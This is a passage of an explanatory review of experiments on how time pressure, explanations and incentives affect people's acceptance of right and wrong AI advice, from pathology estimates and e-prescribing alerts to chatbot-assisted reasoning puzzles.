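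When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones at all three time limits. They could not easily catch these mistakes because the faces had already disappeared from the screen. Each person also saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit, or 258 across the sample, so the experiment is much more informative about how people use good advice than about how often haste makes them accept bad advice. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but the effects were not significant. They suspected that people had done too well unaided for the system to help much.

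### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. Their 28 participants were pathologists, pathology residents and other trained staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate shown, along with one example of a cell the AI had classed as tumour and one it had not. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

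The AI was a real model, quite accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the others. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone was wrong when working with it. Nineteen of these came from the 280 judgements with a countdown and 19 from the 280 without one. Experts also changed from wrong to right 29 times with the AI's advice.

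The equal counts of overturned judgements, 19 against 19, are only weak evidence that the countdown had no effect. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the countdown could have nearly halved or nearly doubled the rate without the experiment detecting it.

The denominator of 280 judgements is also a problem because it includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, and neither could produce an overturned correct judgement. The relevant rate is the share of correct first judgements that experts gave up when the AI was wrong. Experts' unaided estimates were slightly less accurate with the countdown, so they may have had fewer correct judgements to give up. If, for example, there were 60 such opportunities without the countdown and 50 with it, 19 overturned judgements in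 each condition would mean a rise from 32% to 38%.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without advice, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

### The weight people put on advice

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. For each image they calculated

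weight of advice = |final − initial| / (|final − initial| + |final − AI|)

and averaged the result. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, the weight is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. An expert who stays at 20% has a weight of 0, and one who adopts the AI's 40% has a weight of 1. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant rise. This measure can pick up smaller shifts than a count of overturned judgements can, because it also registers changes that don't cross the 25% line.

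Because the formula uses absolute distances, it also gives a positive weight to people who move away from the advice. If the expert in the example ends up at 10%, the weight is 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. If the AI's estimate equals the expert's first estimate, any change gives a weight of 0.5. Ordinary inconsistency over two weeks therefore looks like reliance on the AI, and hurried estimates are probably less consistent. This inconsistency could explain some of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55, although a real increase in reliance is also plausible and would match the drone and face-matching results.

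Among the overturned judgements, the average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, while the average weight of advice was 0.58 without it and 0.65 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But the evidence for greater severity is only suggestive, because each average comes from 19 cases with a wide spread. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in error runs from about −4 to +21 points.

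Across all images, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The interaction between the AI and the countdown was not significant.

### Prescribing with more to check

Doctors entering prescriptions usually have no countdown, but they may have many medicines to prescribe and be interrupted as they work. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, simulated these conditions with 120 medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student worked through nine patient cases, each including one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. Simple cases had three medicines to prescribe and complex ones had eight. In some of the simple cases, the system also interrupted the student with a dose calculation.

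The software gave correct alerts in a third of the cases and none in another third. In the remaining third, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, so students could make both an omission error and a commission error in each of these cases. The table gives the share of students who made each type of error.

| Type of case | Missed the danger, no alerts | Missed the danger, wrong alerts | Withheld the safe medicine, no alerts | Withheld the safe medicine, wrong alerts |
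|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 79% | 3% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 79% | 6% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 13% | 64% |

This design can show whether load changes the effect of automated advice. Wrong alerts did a great deal of harm, but neither interruptions nor complexity significantly increased that harm. If anything, wrong alerts increased missed dangers least in the interrupted cases.

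Load may still matter in prescribing. Students without alerts missed the danger about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, so the extra medicines hadn't made the error much harder to find. The interruption was brief, the half-finished order was still on the screen when it ended, and students had no time limit. With wrong alerts, more than three quarters of students already missed the danger in simple cases, which left limited room for load to increase that share.

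Students did find the complex cases more demanding. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) describes a further analysis of the same experiment, designed to test whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. However, the students who missed the danger had experienced significantly lower load than those who caught it. This makes sense because load can also depend on how much work a person chooses to do. Looking up each medicine and comparing it with the patient's history is hard work, so a student who skips it has an easier time and misses more. Asking reviewers whether they feel overloaded could therefore be misleading, because the least burdened may be those who have stopped checking.

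Logs of how students used the built-in drug reference support this reading. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time in it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Students who never looked up the relevant medicine made more errors. But when the alerts were wrong, 46% of the students who opened the page they needed still missed the danger.

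Complexity also changed how students checked, but not their error rate. They spent 34% of their time in the reference in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. Because complex cases took about twice as long, students read for roughly a minute in both, but that minute was spread over three medicines in simple cases and up to eight in complex ones. They were about equally likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine in both kinds of case.

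### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between findings comes from comparing different outcomes. Rosbach and colleagues contrast research in which time pressure increased dependence on automation with luggage-screening research in which it reduced reliance. But several of these experiments have their clearest results on accuracy, which can rise or fall when people defer more to the machine. Only the pathology experiment counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, and it recorded few such cases.

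The effect of a time limit probably also depends on which part of the task it shortens. In the face-matching experiment, people had only two seconds to look at each pair of faces, which leaves them unsure and gives the advice more influence. A limit on the time after the advice arrives should instead reduce reliance on it, since people need time to change an answer but not to keep it. This would explain the earlier finding that giving people less time to revise after seeing an AI's recommendation usually lowered their reliance on it. The pathologists had ten seconds in total to study the tissue, read the AI's estimate and settle on a number, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

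A second task may work differently. In the flight simulation, nothing alerted people to the machine's mistakes, so they could catch them only by checking the gauges unprompted. Steering and fuel tasks competed for the attention this required. The interruption in the prescribing experiment paused the main task but didn't compete with it. Continuous multitasking should therefore increase omission errors in particular, while having only a short look at the evidence should mainly make people accept a wrong recommendation that is already in front of them. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of load on the same task, so this remains a guess.

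## Explained AI advice under time pressure: puzzles, spam reviews and vehicle assignment

The automated aids in those experiments gave little or no reason for their advice. In a few newer experiments, people saw the AI's reasons as well as its answer, and the experimenters varied how much time people had.

### Prescribing for sick aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues describe two experiments in which people played doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a few observed symptoms and its own list of rules, which the player used to choose a medicine. In one example, the alien has brain fog, a migraine, bloating, thirst and vomiting. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with a migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. Brain fog also leads to broken bones, and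 broken bones with thirst and vomiting call for vitamins. Both medicines are valid, but tranquilizers are better because they account for four of the observed symptoms and vitamins for only three.

The AI named a medicine and gave one intermediate symptom as its reason, such as low blood pressure for tranquilizers. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Swaroop and colleagues counted accepting either of the last two as overreliance, so their false acceptance rates include both. Checking the explanation doesn't help much with a second-best medicine, because the explanation is true. A player who confirms that the alien has broken bones still doesn't know whether another medicine is better than vitamins.

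One group of players worked alone. A second saw the AI's advice and the reason for it along with the puzzle. A third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of all three conditions. Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when the advice came after a first answer. The second timer turned red at zero, but players could keep going.

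In the larger experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. In the accuracy figures, a second-best medicine counts as half correct.

| Group | Imperfect advice accepted: no timers | Imperfect advice accepted: timers | Seconds per puzzle: no timers | Seconds per puzzle: timers | Accuracy: no timers | Accuracy: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |
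| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| Advice second | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |
| Mixture | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 73% | 73% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant and is one of the clearest signs that hurried people accept more bad advice when it comes with a reason. The rise from 36% to 44% could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy hardly changed, though, because only 40% of the recommendations were imperfect. Accepting 18 percentage points more of the imperfect ones affects about 7 puzzles in 100, and half of those would still earn half credit. The timers reduced accuracy far more among players who worked alone, so the AI protected people from the time pressure even though they accepted more of its errors.

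Time pressure seems to do more harm when the advice comes first, but Swaroop and colleagues did not test that interaction directly. They found significant differences between the AI groups with timers and none without, which doesn't show that the effect of the timers depended on the order of advice. By a rough calculation from their standard errors, the rise with timers was 10 points larger with advice first, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +27 points, so the order may have made no difference.

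An earlier experiment with 159 people found less evidence of an effect from time pressure. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. When advice came first, players accepted 51% of the imperfect recommendations without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. But the untimed blocks were a poor baseline, because once people had worked under the timers, they kept up the same pace without them. They averaged 48 seconds per puzzle in the untimed blocks, compared with 76 seconds for the people in the larger experiment who never saw a timer. Similarly, the drone searchers kept complying with their aid after the deadline was removed.

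In both experiments, people who accepted a lot of imperfect advice early on mostly kept doing so. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group under time pressure, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The others did about equally well either way, and were faster with advice first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest choosing the order to suit the person and the puzzle, but splitting one group in half by behaviour and then again by difficulty leaves few people in each comparison.

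Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiments can't show what effect the explanations had. Hurried players might have accepted as much bad advice if the AI had only named a medicine. They might even have accepted more, since checking an explanation took only one rule and could have helped them spot some of the wrong answers.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is one explanation for why early advice might be harder to resist. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 account, people who see a possible answer start from it and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach something plausible, which is usually too close to where they started. People with less time should therefore adjust less.

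Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested how time limits affect acceptance of wrong AI predictions. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and an AI's prediction with no reasons for it. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early, so they gained nothing by rushing. The experimenters had reversed eight correct predictions to create errors that an attentive person could catch. People accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. Each extra second lowered acceptance by about one percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

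The AI also made about seven mistakes of its own among the other 28 cases. At every time limit, people disagreed with it on only about 10% of those 28 cases, or fewer than three per person. Even if all those disagreements were over the AI's mistakes, people still accepted roughly 60% or more of the mistakes. The extra time seems to have helped mainly when the facts clearly contradicted the AI. The persuasion experiments suggest the same limit, since distraction can only hide a flaw that the reader would otherwise have noticed.

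Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Leaving out what the person believed beforehand, it comes to

odds of a pass = E^α × A^β

Here E is how many times as likely the student's record would be if the student passed as if they failed, and A is the same ratio for the AI's prediction. A perfectly rational judge has α = β = 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the judge gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

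Suppose the record favours a fail by ten to one, so E is 0.1, and the AI predicts a pass. The experimenters had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, so A is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The odds of a pass are then 0.57, and a rational judge rejects the prediction. If β is 1.5, the odds rise to 1.35 and the judge accepts it. If β stays at 1 and α drops to 0.5, the odds rise to about 1.8 and the judge also accepts it.

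Someone who has had time to read only half the record is in much the same position as the judge with the low α. They can sensibly follow an AI with a reputation for 85% accuracy, even though this one was right on only 58% of the test cases. So people under time pressure may agree with the AI more often because they give it too much weight or because they have too little evidence, and these causes can't be distinguished from the agreement rate alone.

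A second experiment, with 479 people, gives stronger evidence that the AI's answer itself caused people's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 62% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same time but saw the AI's prediction. People who had 18 seconds for every case were right 36.4% of the time, so the extra seven seconds made almost no difference.

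Another group got 25 seconds for these cases and was told that the AI's confidence was low. Their accuracy was 43.8%, significantly higher than in the other groups with AI advice but still far below that of people working alone. No group saw the confidence label without the adjusted time limits, so the label may have helped by itself or only together with the extra time. The label was also a warning about the AI's answer, unlike an explanation that supports it.

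Less time didn't always increase agreement, either. One group had 10 seconds for cases where the AI was confident and 25 for the rest, without being told why. They agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, compared with 88% for people who had 18 seconds for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the group came to distrust the AI because they had more time only for its weakest predictions.

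### When the pressure falls

The previous experiments limited how long people had to decide with the AI's answer already on the screen. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied the time before and after the AI's suggestion, in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. As noted earlier, less time to revise usually lowered reliance on the AI. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task, and people generally stuck to their first answers.

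By contrast, less time made people follow the AI more on the errors that Rastogi and colleagues had planted. Both results make sense if people need time to change an answer but not to keep it. Having less time to reconsider would then favour whichever answer came first, the AI's or the person's own. The players of the alien puzzles who saw advice second had less time both to work out a good first answer and to abandon it, which might be why their false acceptance rate rose only a little.

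Under the timers, asking the alien players for a first answer added 14 seconds per puzzle, though the delay may be smaller for skilled work. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares showing participants the AI's findings on an X-ray immediately with having them record their own first. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two approaches took about the same time, but experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI, even when it is right.

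Answering first also affects which explanations people read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when it confirmed what they had already chosen. People who had made their first choice quickly also spent less time on the second. Answering first therefore offers less protection when a hurried reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, because the reviewer will probably skim the explanation and move on.

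*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment, examined timing in a much longer task. People had 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only for the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. Compared with people who started alone, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes but tended to write worse ones when given 30.

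In an article for the University of Chicago, Claire Fu reports that people who had the chatbot from the start made barely more arguments that differed from the chatbot's when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while people who started alone made substantially more. The experiment measured essay quality, not how often people accept wrong answers, but it is another case in which people who began with the AI's ideas made little use of extra time to go beyond them.

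### Fake hotel reviews

Another experiment varied both the explanations and the pressure. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and then decided again. The verdict came with no explanation, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, or with a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT that a review was genuine or that it was fake and asked it to explain why in under 50 words, so it could argue fluently for a wrong verdict as well as for a right one.

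People worked without pressure, with the prospect of losing part of a bonus, or with a limit of 30 seconds. Without a limit they took about 30 seconds on average, but with the limit they took only 20. Players in the alien task also hurried more than they needed to, taking 41 of the suggested 60 seconds. Part of the harm from a deadline may therefore come from feeling rushed, and even a timer that looks generous could make reviewers careless.

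The researchers measured how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. The table shows how each kind of pressure changed these two rates, compared with the same explanation without pressure.

| Explanation | Possible loss of pay | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change in taking right advice; less resistance to wrong advice | Little change in taking right advice; less resistance to wrong advice |
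| Highlighted words | More taking of right advice; no change in resistance | Less of both |
| Written by ChatGPT | Less of both | Less of both |

Without time pressure, the written explanations helped people accept right advice and resist wrong advice. The time limit cancelled this benefit. That would be an interaction between time pressure and explanations, and it would worry anyone who hopes explanations will help busy reviewers catch mistakes.

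The researchers concluded that hurried people relied more on the AI. One participant said they followed the AI whenever there was a time limit. But if people had just deferred to the AI more, they would have taken more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Instead, the time limit made them switch to right advice less often with either kind of explanation. In signal detection terms, this looks more like poorer discrimination between right and wrong advice than a lower threshold for accepting advice.

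The evidence for an interaction is weak because the regressions include separate terms for pressure and explanation type but none for their combination. The differences between averages in the table might therefore be partly noise. People were also close to guessing on this task. Some checked for typos, others looked for specific details, and several admitted that they found nothing to base a judgment on. Readers with no evidence of their own have little to check an explanation against, so the results may not carry over to reviewers who know their subject.

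### Vehicle assignments in 12 or 25 seconds

The most direct test of whether better explanations protect people under time pressure used a military-style planning task. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a version of this task in which people see a map with a search area, two vehicles and the route each would take. The vehicles can travel by air, land or water.

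Tatasciore and Loft varied the time limit (25 or 12 seconds) and the system's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about its advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a common scheme with three levels of transparency. The first covers the automation's goals, the second adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds the projected outcome of following it.

People used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload with 12 seconds than with 25. Fuller information improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, note that the shorter limit also made people worse at detecting the system's errors.

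Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing whether explanations and time pressure interact, and it found no sign that fuller explanations make time pressure less harmful. In the hotel review experiment, by contrast, the benefit of written explanations disappeared under the time limit. One possible reason is that a hurried person can take in a projected route or outcome at a glance but has to read through a paragraph. Like other null results on interactions, this one doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The experiment also tested information that was helpful on the whole, so it can't show whether a persuasive argument for a wrong answer becomes more persuasive when people are in a hurry.

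In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 military cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch drone attacks. The researchers expected the shorter time limit to make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect they reported on the number of attacks came from the type of scenario. They measured attacks rather than agreement with bad advice, so they could have missed overreliance. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt for their decisions fell from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit and from 75 to 69 when an AI advised them.

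The benefit of fuller information in the vehicle task isn't entirely settled. In a later experiment, it made people faster but no more accurate, although the same research group still finds a gain in accuracy when it pools its results. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. They expected it to help most without one. People did seem to examine the information more closely then, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

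## Reasoning problems with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In the hotel-review, vehicle and alien experiments, the AI's advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Chatbot users choose when to ask, and can then question or ignore the answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

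### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives a well-known example of such a puzzle. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes.

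Each puzzle came with a ChatGPT window, which people could use as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT randomly give either the right answer to the current puzzle or the tempting wrong one, along with a short explanation. The instructions did not affect its answers about anything else. People could catch a wrong answer by checking the arithmetic.

In Study 1, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory, a third of them without the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8%. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less (Shaw and Nave give 15 in their summary).

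These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, a 14-point loss overall means a loss of about 27 points on the rest. When people opened the chat, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. That gives a d′ of only about 0.6, with a very low threshold for accepting answers.

But the false acceptance rate of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was one people tend to reach on their own. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many people who gave the chatbot's answer might have made the same mistake without it. The estimated 27-point loss is a better measure of the harm.

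The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher than that of people working alone, averaged over right and wrong advice. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 added time pressure. Of its 485 participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. In the table, frequent users are people who opened the chat at least twice.

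| | No timer | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

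By this measure, the timer did not make people accept more wrong advice. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the change at about −9 to +4 points, so a large rise looks unlikely. But people followed right advice less often, which suggests they got worse at telling right advice from wrong. With the timer, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

The interaction between time pressure and whether the advice was right was not significant. The timer reduced the odds of following right advice more than the odds of following wrong advice, with an estimated ratio of 0.61 between the two effects (95% interval 0.34 to 1.10). So the timer could have badly damaged people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, or not damaged it at all. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure changes the effect of explanations.

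People can solve fewer puzzles without accepting wrong advice more often, because they can reject a wrong answer and still not find the right one. This partly explains why frequent users' accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies and looked at what people did after opening the chat and getting a wrong answer. With the timer, only 6.2% rejected it and solved the puzzle, about 12 points fewer than without the timer. Another 13.8% rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, about 8 points more. The remaining 80% accepted the wrong answer, only about 4 points more than without the timer.

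Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased acceptance of wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 3.19 (95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). But the ratio compares acceptances with successful corrections, and it is large mainly because corrections became rare. This would be a serious problem for a reviewer who has to supply the right answer, and much less of one for a reviewer who only has to reject the wrong answer.

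Shaw and Nave also counted timeouts as errors, so someone who ran out of time while reading the chatbot's answer was marked wrong without having accepted it. If the follow rates include timeouts too, they understate how often people who answered followed the chatbot. For example, if a tenth of the people who opened the chat ran out of time, those who finished would have followed wrong advice 80% of the time, not 72.3%, and false acceptance would have risen a little under the timer after all. This would also explain why the pooled figure is 80%.

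People also chose whether to open the chat. Typing a question and reading the reply took up part of the 30 seconds, so hurried people may have asked only when they were stuck, or only if they typed fast. The follow rates therefore compare different kinds of people on different puzzles, even though the timer was assigned at random. Comparisons of frequent users have the same problem, because Shaw and Nave identified these users by their behavior during the experiment. Their accuracy also includes puzzles they answered without opening the chat, where the timer hurt them as it hurt everyone else.

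One way to avoid the selection problem is to count every puzzle for which the chatbot was set to be wrong, whether or not people opened the chatbot. By that count, people accepted its wrong answer on roughly 40% of these puzzles without the timer (54% × 75%) and 36% with the timer (50% × 72%).

The clearest result is that time pressure made people less accurate, with or without a chatbot. In the pooled data, the timer lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when people had no chatbot, 13.5 when the chatbot was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. Hurried people were far more accurate with a correct chatbot than alone. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot buffers the effect of time pressure, but on average the drop was the same with it as without a chatbot. Only frequent users had a smaller drop, and that comparison has the problems already described.

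In the alien puzzles, by contrast, timers clearly raised acceptance of imperfect advice that came first. That advice took no time to obtain, and acceptance started at 41%, which left more room to rise than starting at 75%.

### Pay and immediate feedback

Study 3 dropped the timer and included measures to make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

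d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so people seem to have got better at telling good advice from bad. A general rise in suspicion would have made them reject more right advice as well. The improvement suggests that many people in the other experiments could have caught the errors but didn't try hard enough.

But wrong advice still did harm. With pay and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without a chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a difference of 19 points. The other group solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a difference of 12 points. The gap between 19 and 12 could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, compared with working alone.

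The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Feedback probably did more than motivate people, because anyone who copied a wrong answer found out within seconds that the chatbot was unreliable. Most reviewers wouldn't find out that fast, if at all, though seeded audits could reveal some of their mistakes. We also don't know whether pay and feedback would help people who have only 30 seconds.

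### Is it unreasonable to follow the chatbot?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it override both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is delegating part of a task while still thinking, as when using a calculator. In their theory, AI is a "System 3" alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists call Systems 1 and 2.

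One problem is that the experiments recorded people's answers but not how carefully they thought. Shaw and Nave counted any acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender and any successful correction as offloading. A person who read a wrong explanation closely and found it convincing would count as surrendering, while someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation would count as neither.

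A more basic objection is that following a source that is usually right can be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right, as it often is. Wharton Executive Education (2026) concludes from the experiments that the danger was deference to AI, but deference also produced the 25-point gain.

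The figures from Study 1 support the objection. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right with probability p, having it would break even when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

which gives p = 0.36. So the chatbot could have been wrong on more than 60% of the puzzles before people would have done better without it. They also had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged it.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers a more useful test: whether people defer to a system beyond what it has shown it can do. By that standard, it is hard to blame participants in Studies 1 and 2, who had little evidence about the chatbot's accuracy. The case against those in Study 3 is stronger, since they saw their own mistakes and still followed 58% of the wrong advice. Shaw warned The Capitol Forum that people who see an AI do well at structured tasks such as coding may start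 relying on it where it is less accurate.

Always following a reliable AI may be reasonable for a user, who will mostly be right. A reviewer who does the same will catch none of the AI's errors, which defeats the purpose of having a reviewer.

The theory also has weaker support than the results. Shaw and Nave build on the popular two-system models, which De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* rest on poorly conceived assumptions about what intuition and deliberation each do. Shaw and Nave suggest that people scrutinize the AI's output less because it is fluent and confident, but they didn't vary its fluency or confidence, or compare answers with and without explanations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that they did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

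### Fewer "I don't know" answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used an AI that was nearly always wrong, to address the objection that following AI is usually sensible. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make them up. People could always decline to answer. None of the experiments varied time pressure.

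In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

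| How people got the AI's advice | Declined, no stakes: without AI | Declined, no stakes: with AI | Declined, stakes: without AI | Declined, stakes: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically, with reminders of the stakes | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The automatic version is useful because it removes the selection problem in Shaw and Nave's design. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw's advice that researchers let people decide whether and how to consult a live chatbot. That is closer to how people use chatbots, but it makes a false acceptance rate harder to interpret. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference, at least for declining to answer.

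Stakes made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI less often and gave more right answers when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected stakes to change how much the AI reduced "I don't know" answers, but they found no significant effect of this kind in any of the three experiments.

They suggest that seeing a fluent reply lowers people's threshold for answering, so they answer when they know less. The confidence ratings fit at least as well with the explanation that people treated the AI's answer as good evidence. If people had only lowered their threshold, they should have answered with less confidence than before, but without stakes, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The stakes then made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. Their mistake seems to have been trusting the AI, and they had no feedback to correct it.

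That also weakens the claim that sensible delegation can't explain the results. Participants didn't know the advice was bad, and a wrong entry in a trusted film guide might have had the same effect. No group got advice from a person or a reference book for comparison.

Even so, the AI also misled some people who could have answered correctly. When nothing was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI, so some must have given up a right answer or never tried to recall it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be smaller with an AI that is usually right. Several newer models answered most of the six questions correctly.

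Adding an "unsure" button to a review form may therefore help less than hoped, because reviewers who have just read a confident answer may no longer feel unsure.

### Starting with or without the chatbot

A reviewer also needs to know the material well enough to notice a mistake. The essay experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* gives some evidence on how this knowledge depends on time and on when people get access to AI. Its 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a deal from a company that had contaminated the town's water. The company would address the contamination if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and a chatbot that could answer questions about all seven.

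The researchers gave each essay a point for every valid argument, reference to a document and assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and took points off for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot for the first third of the time averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. This advantage tended to reverse with 30 minutes, and the interaction between time and access to AI was significant (p < 0.001).

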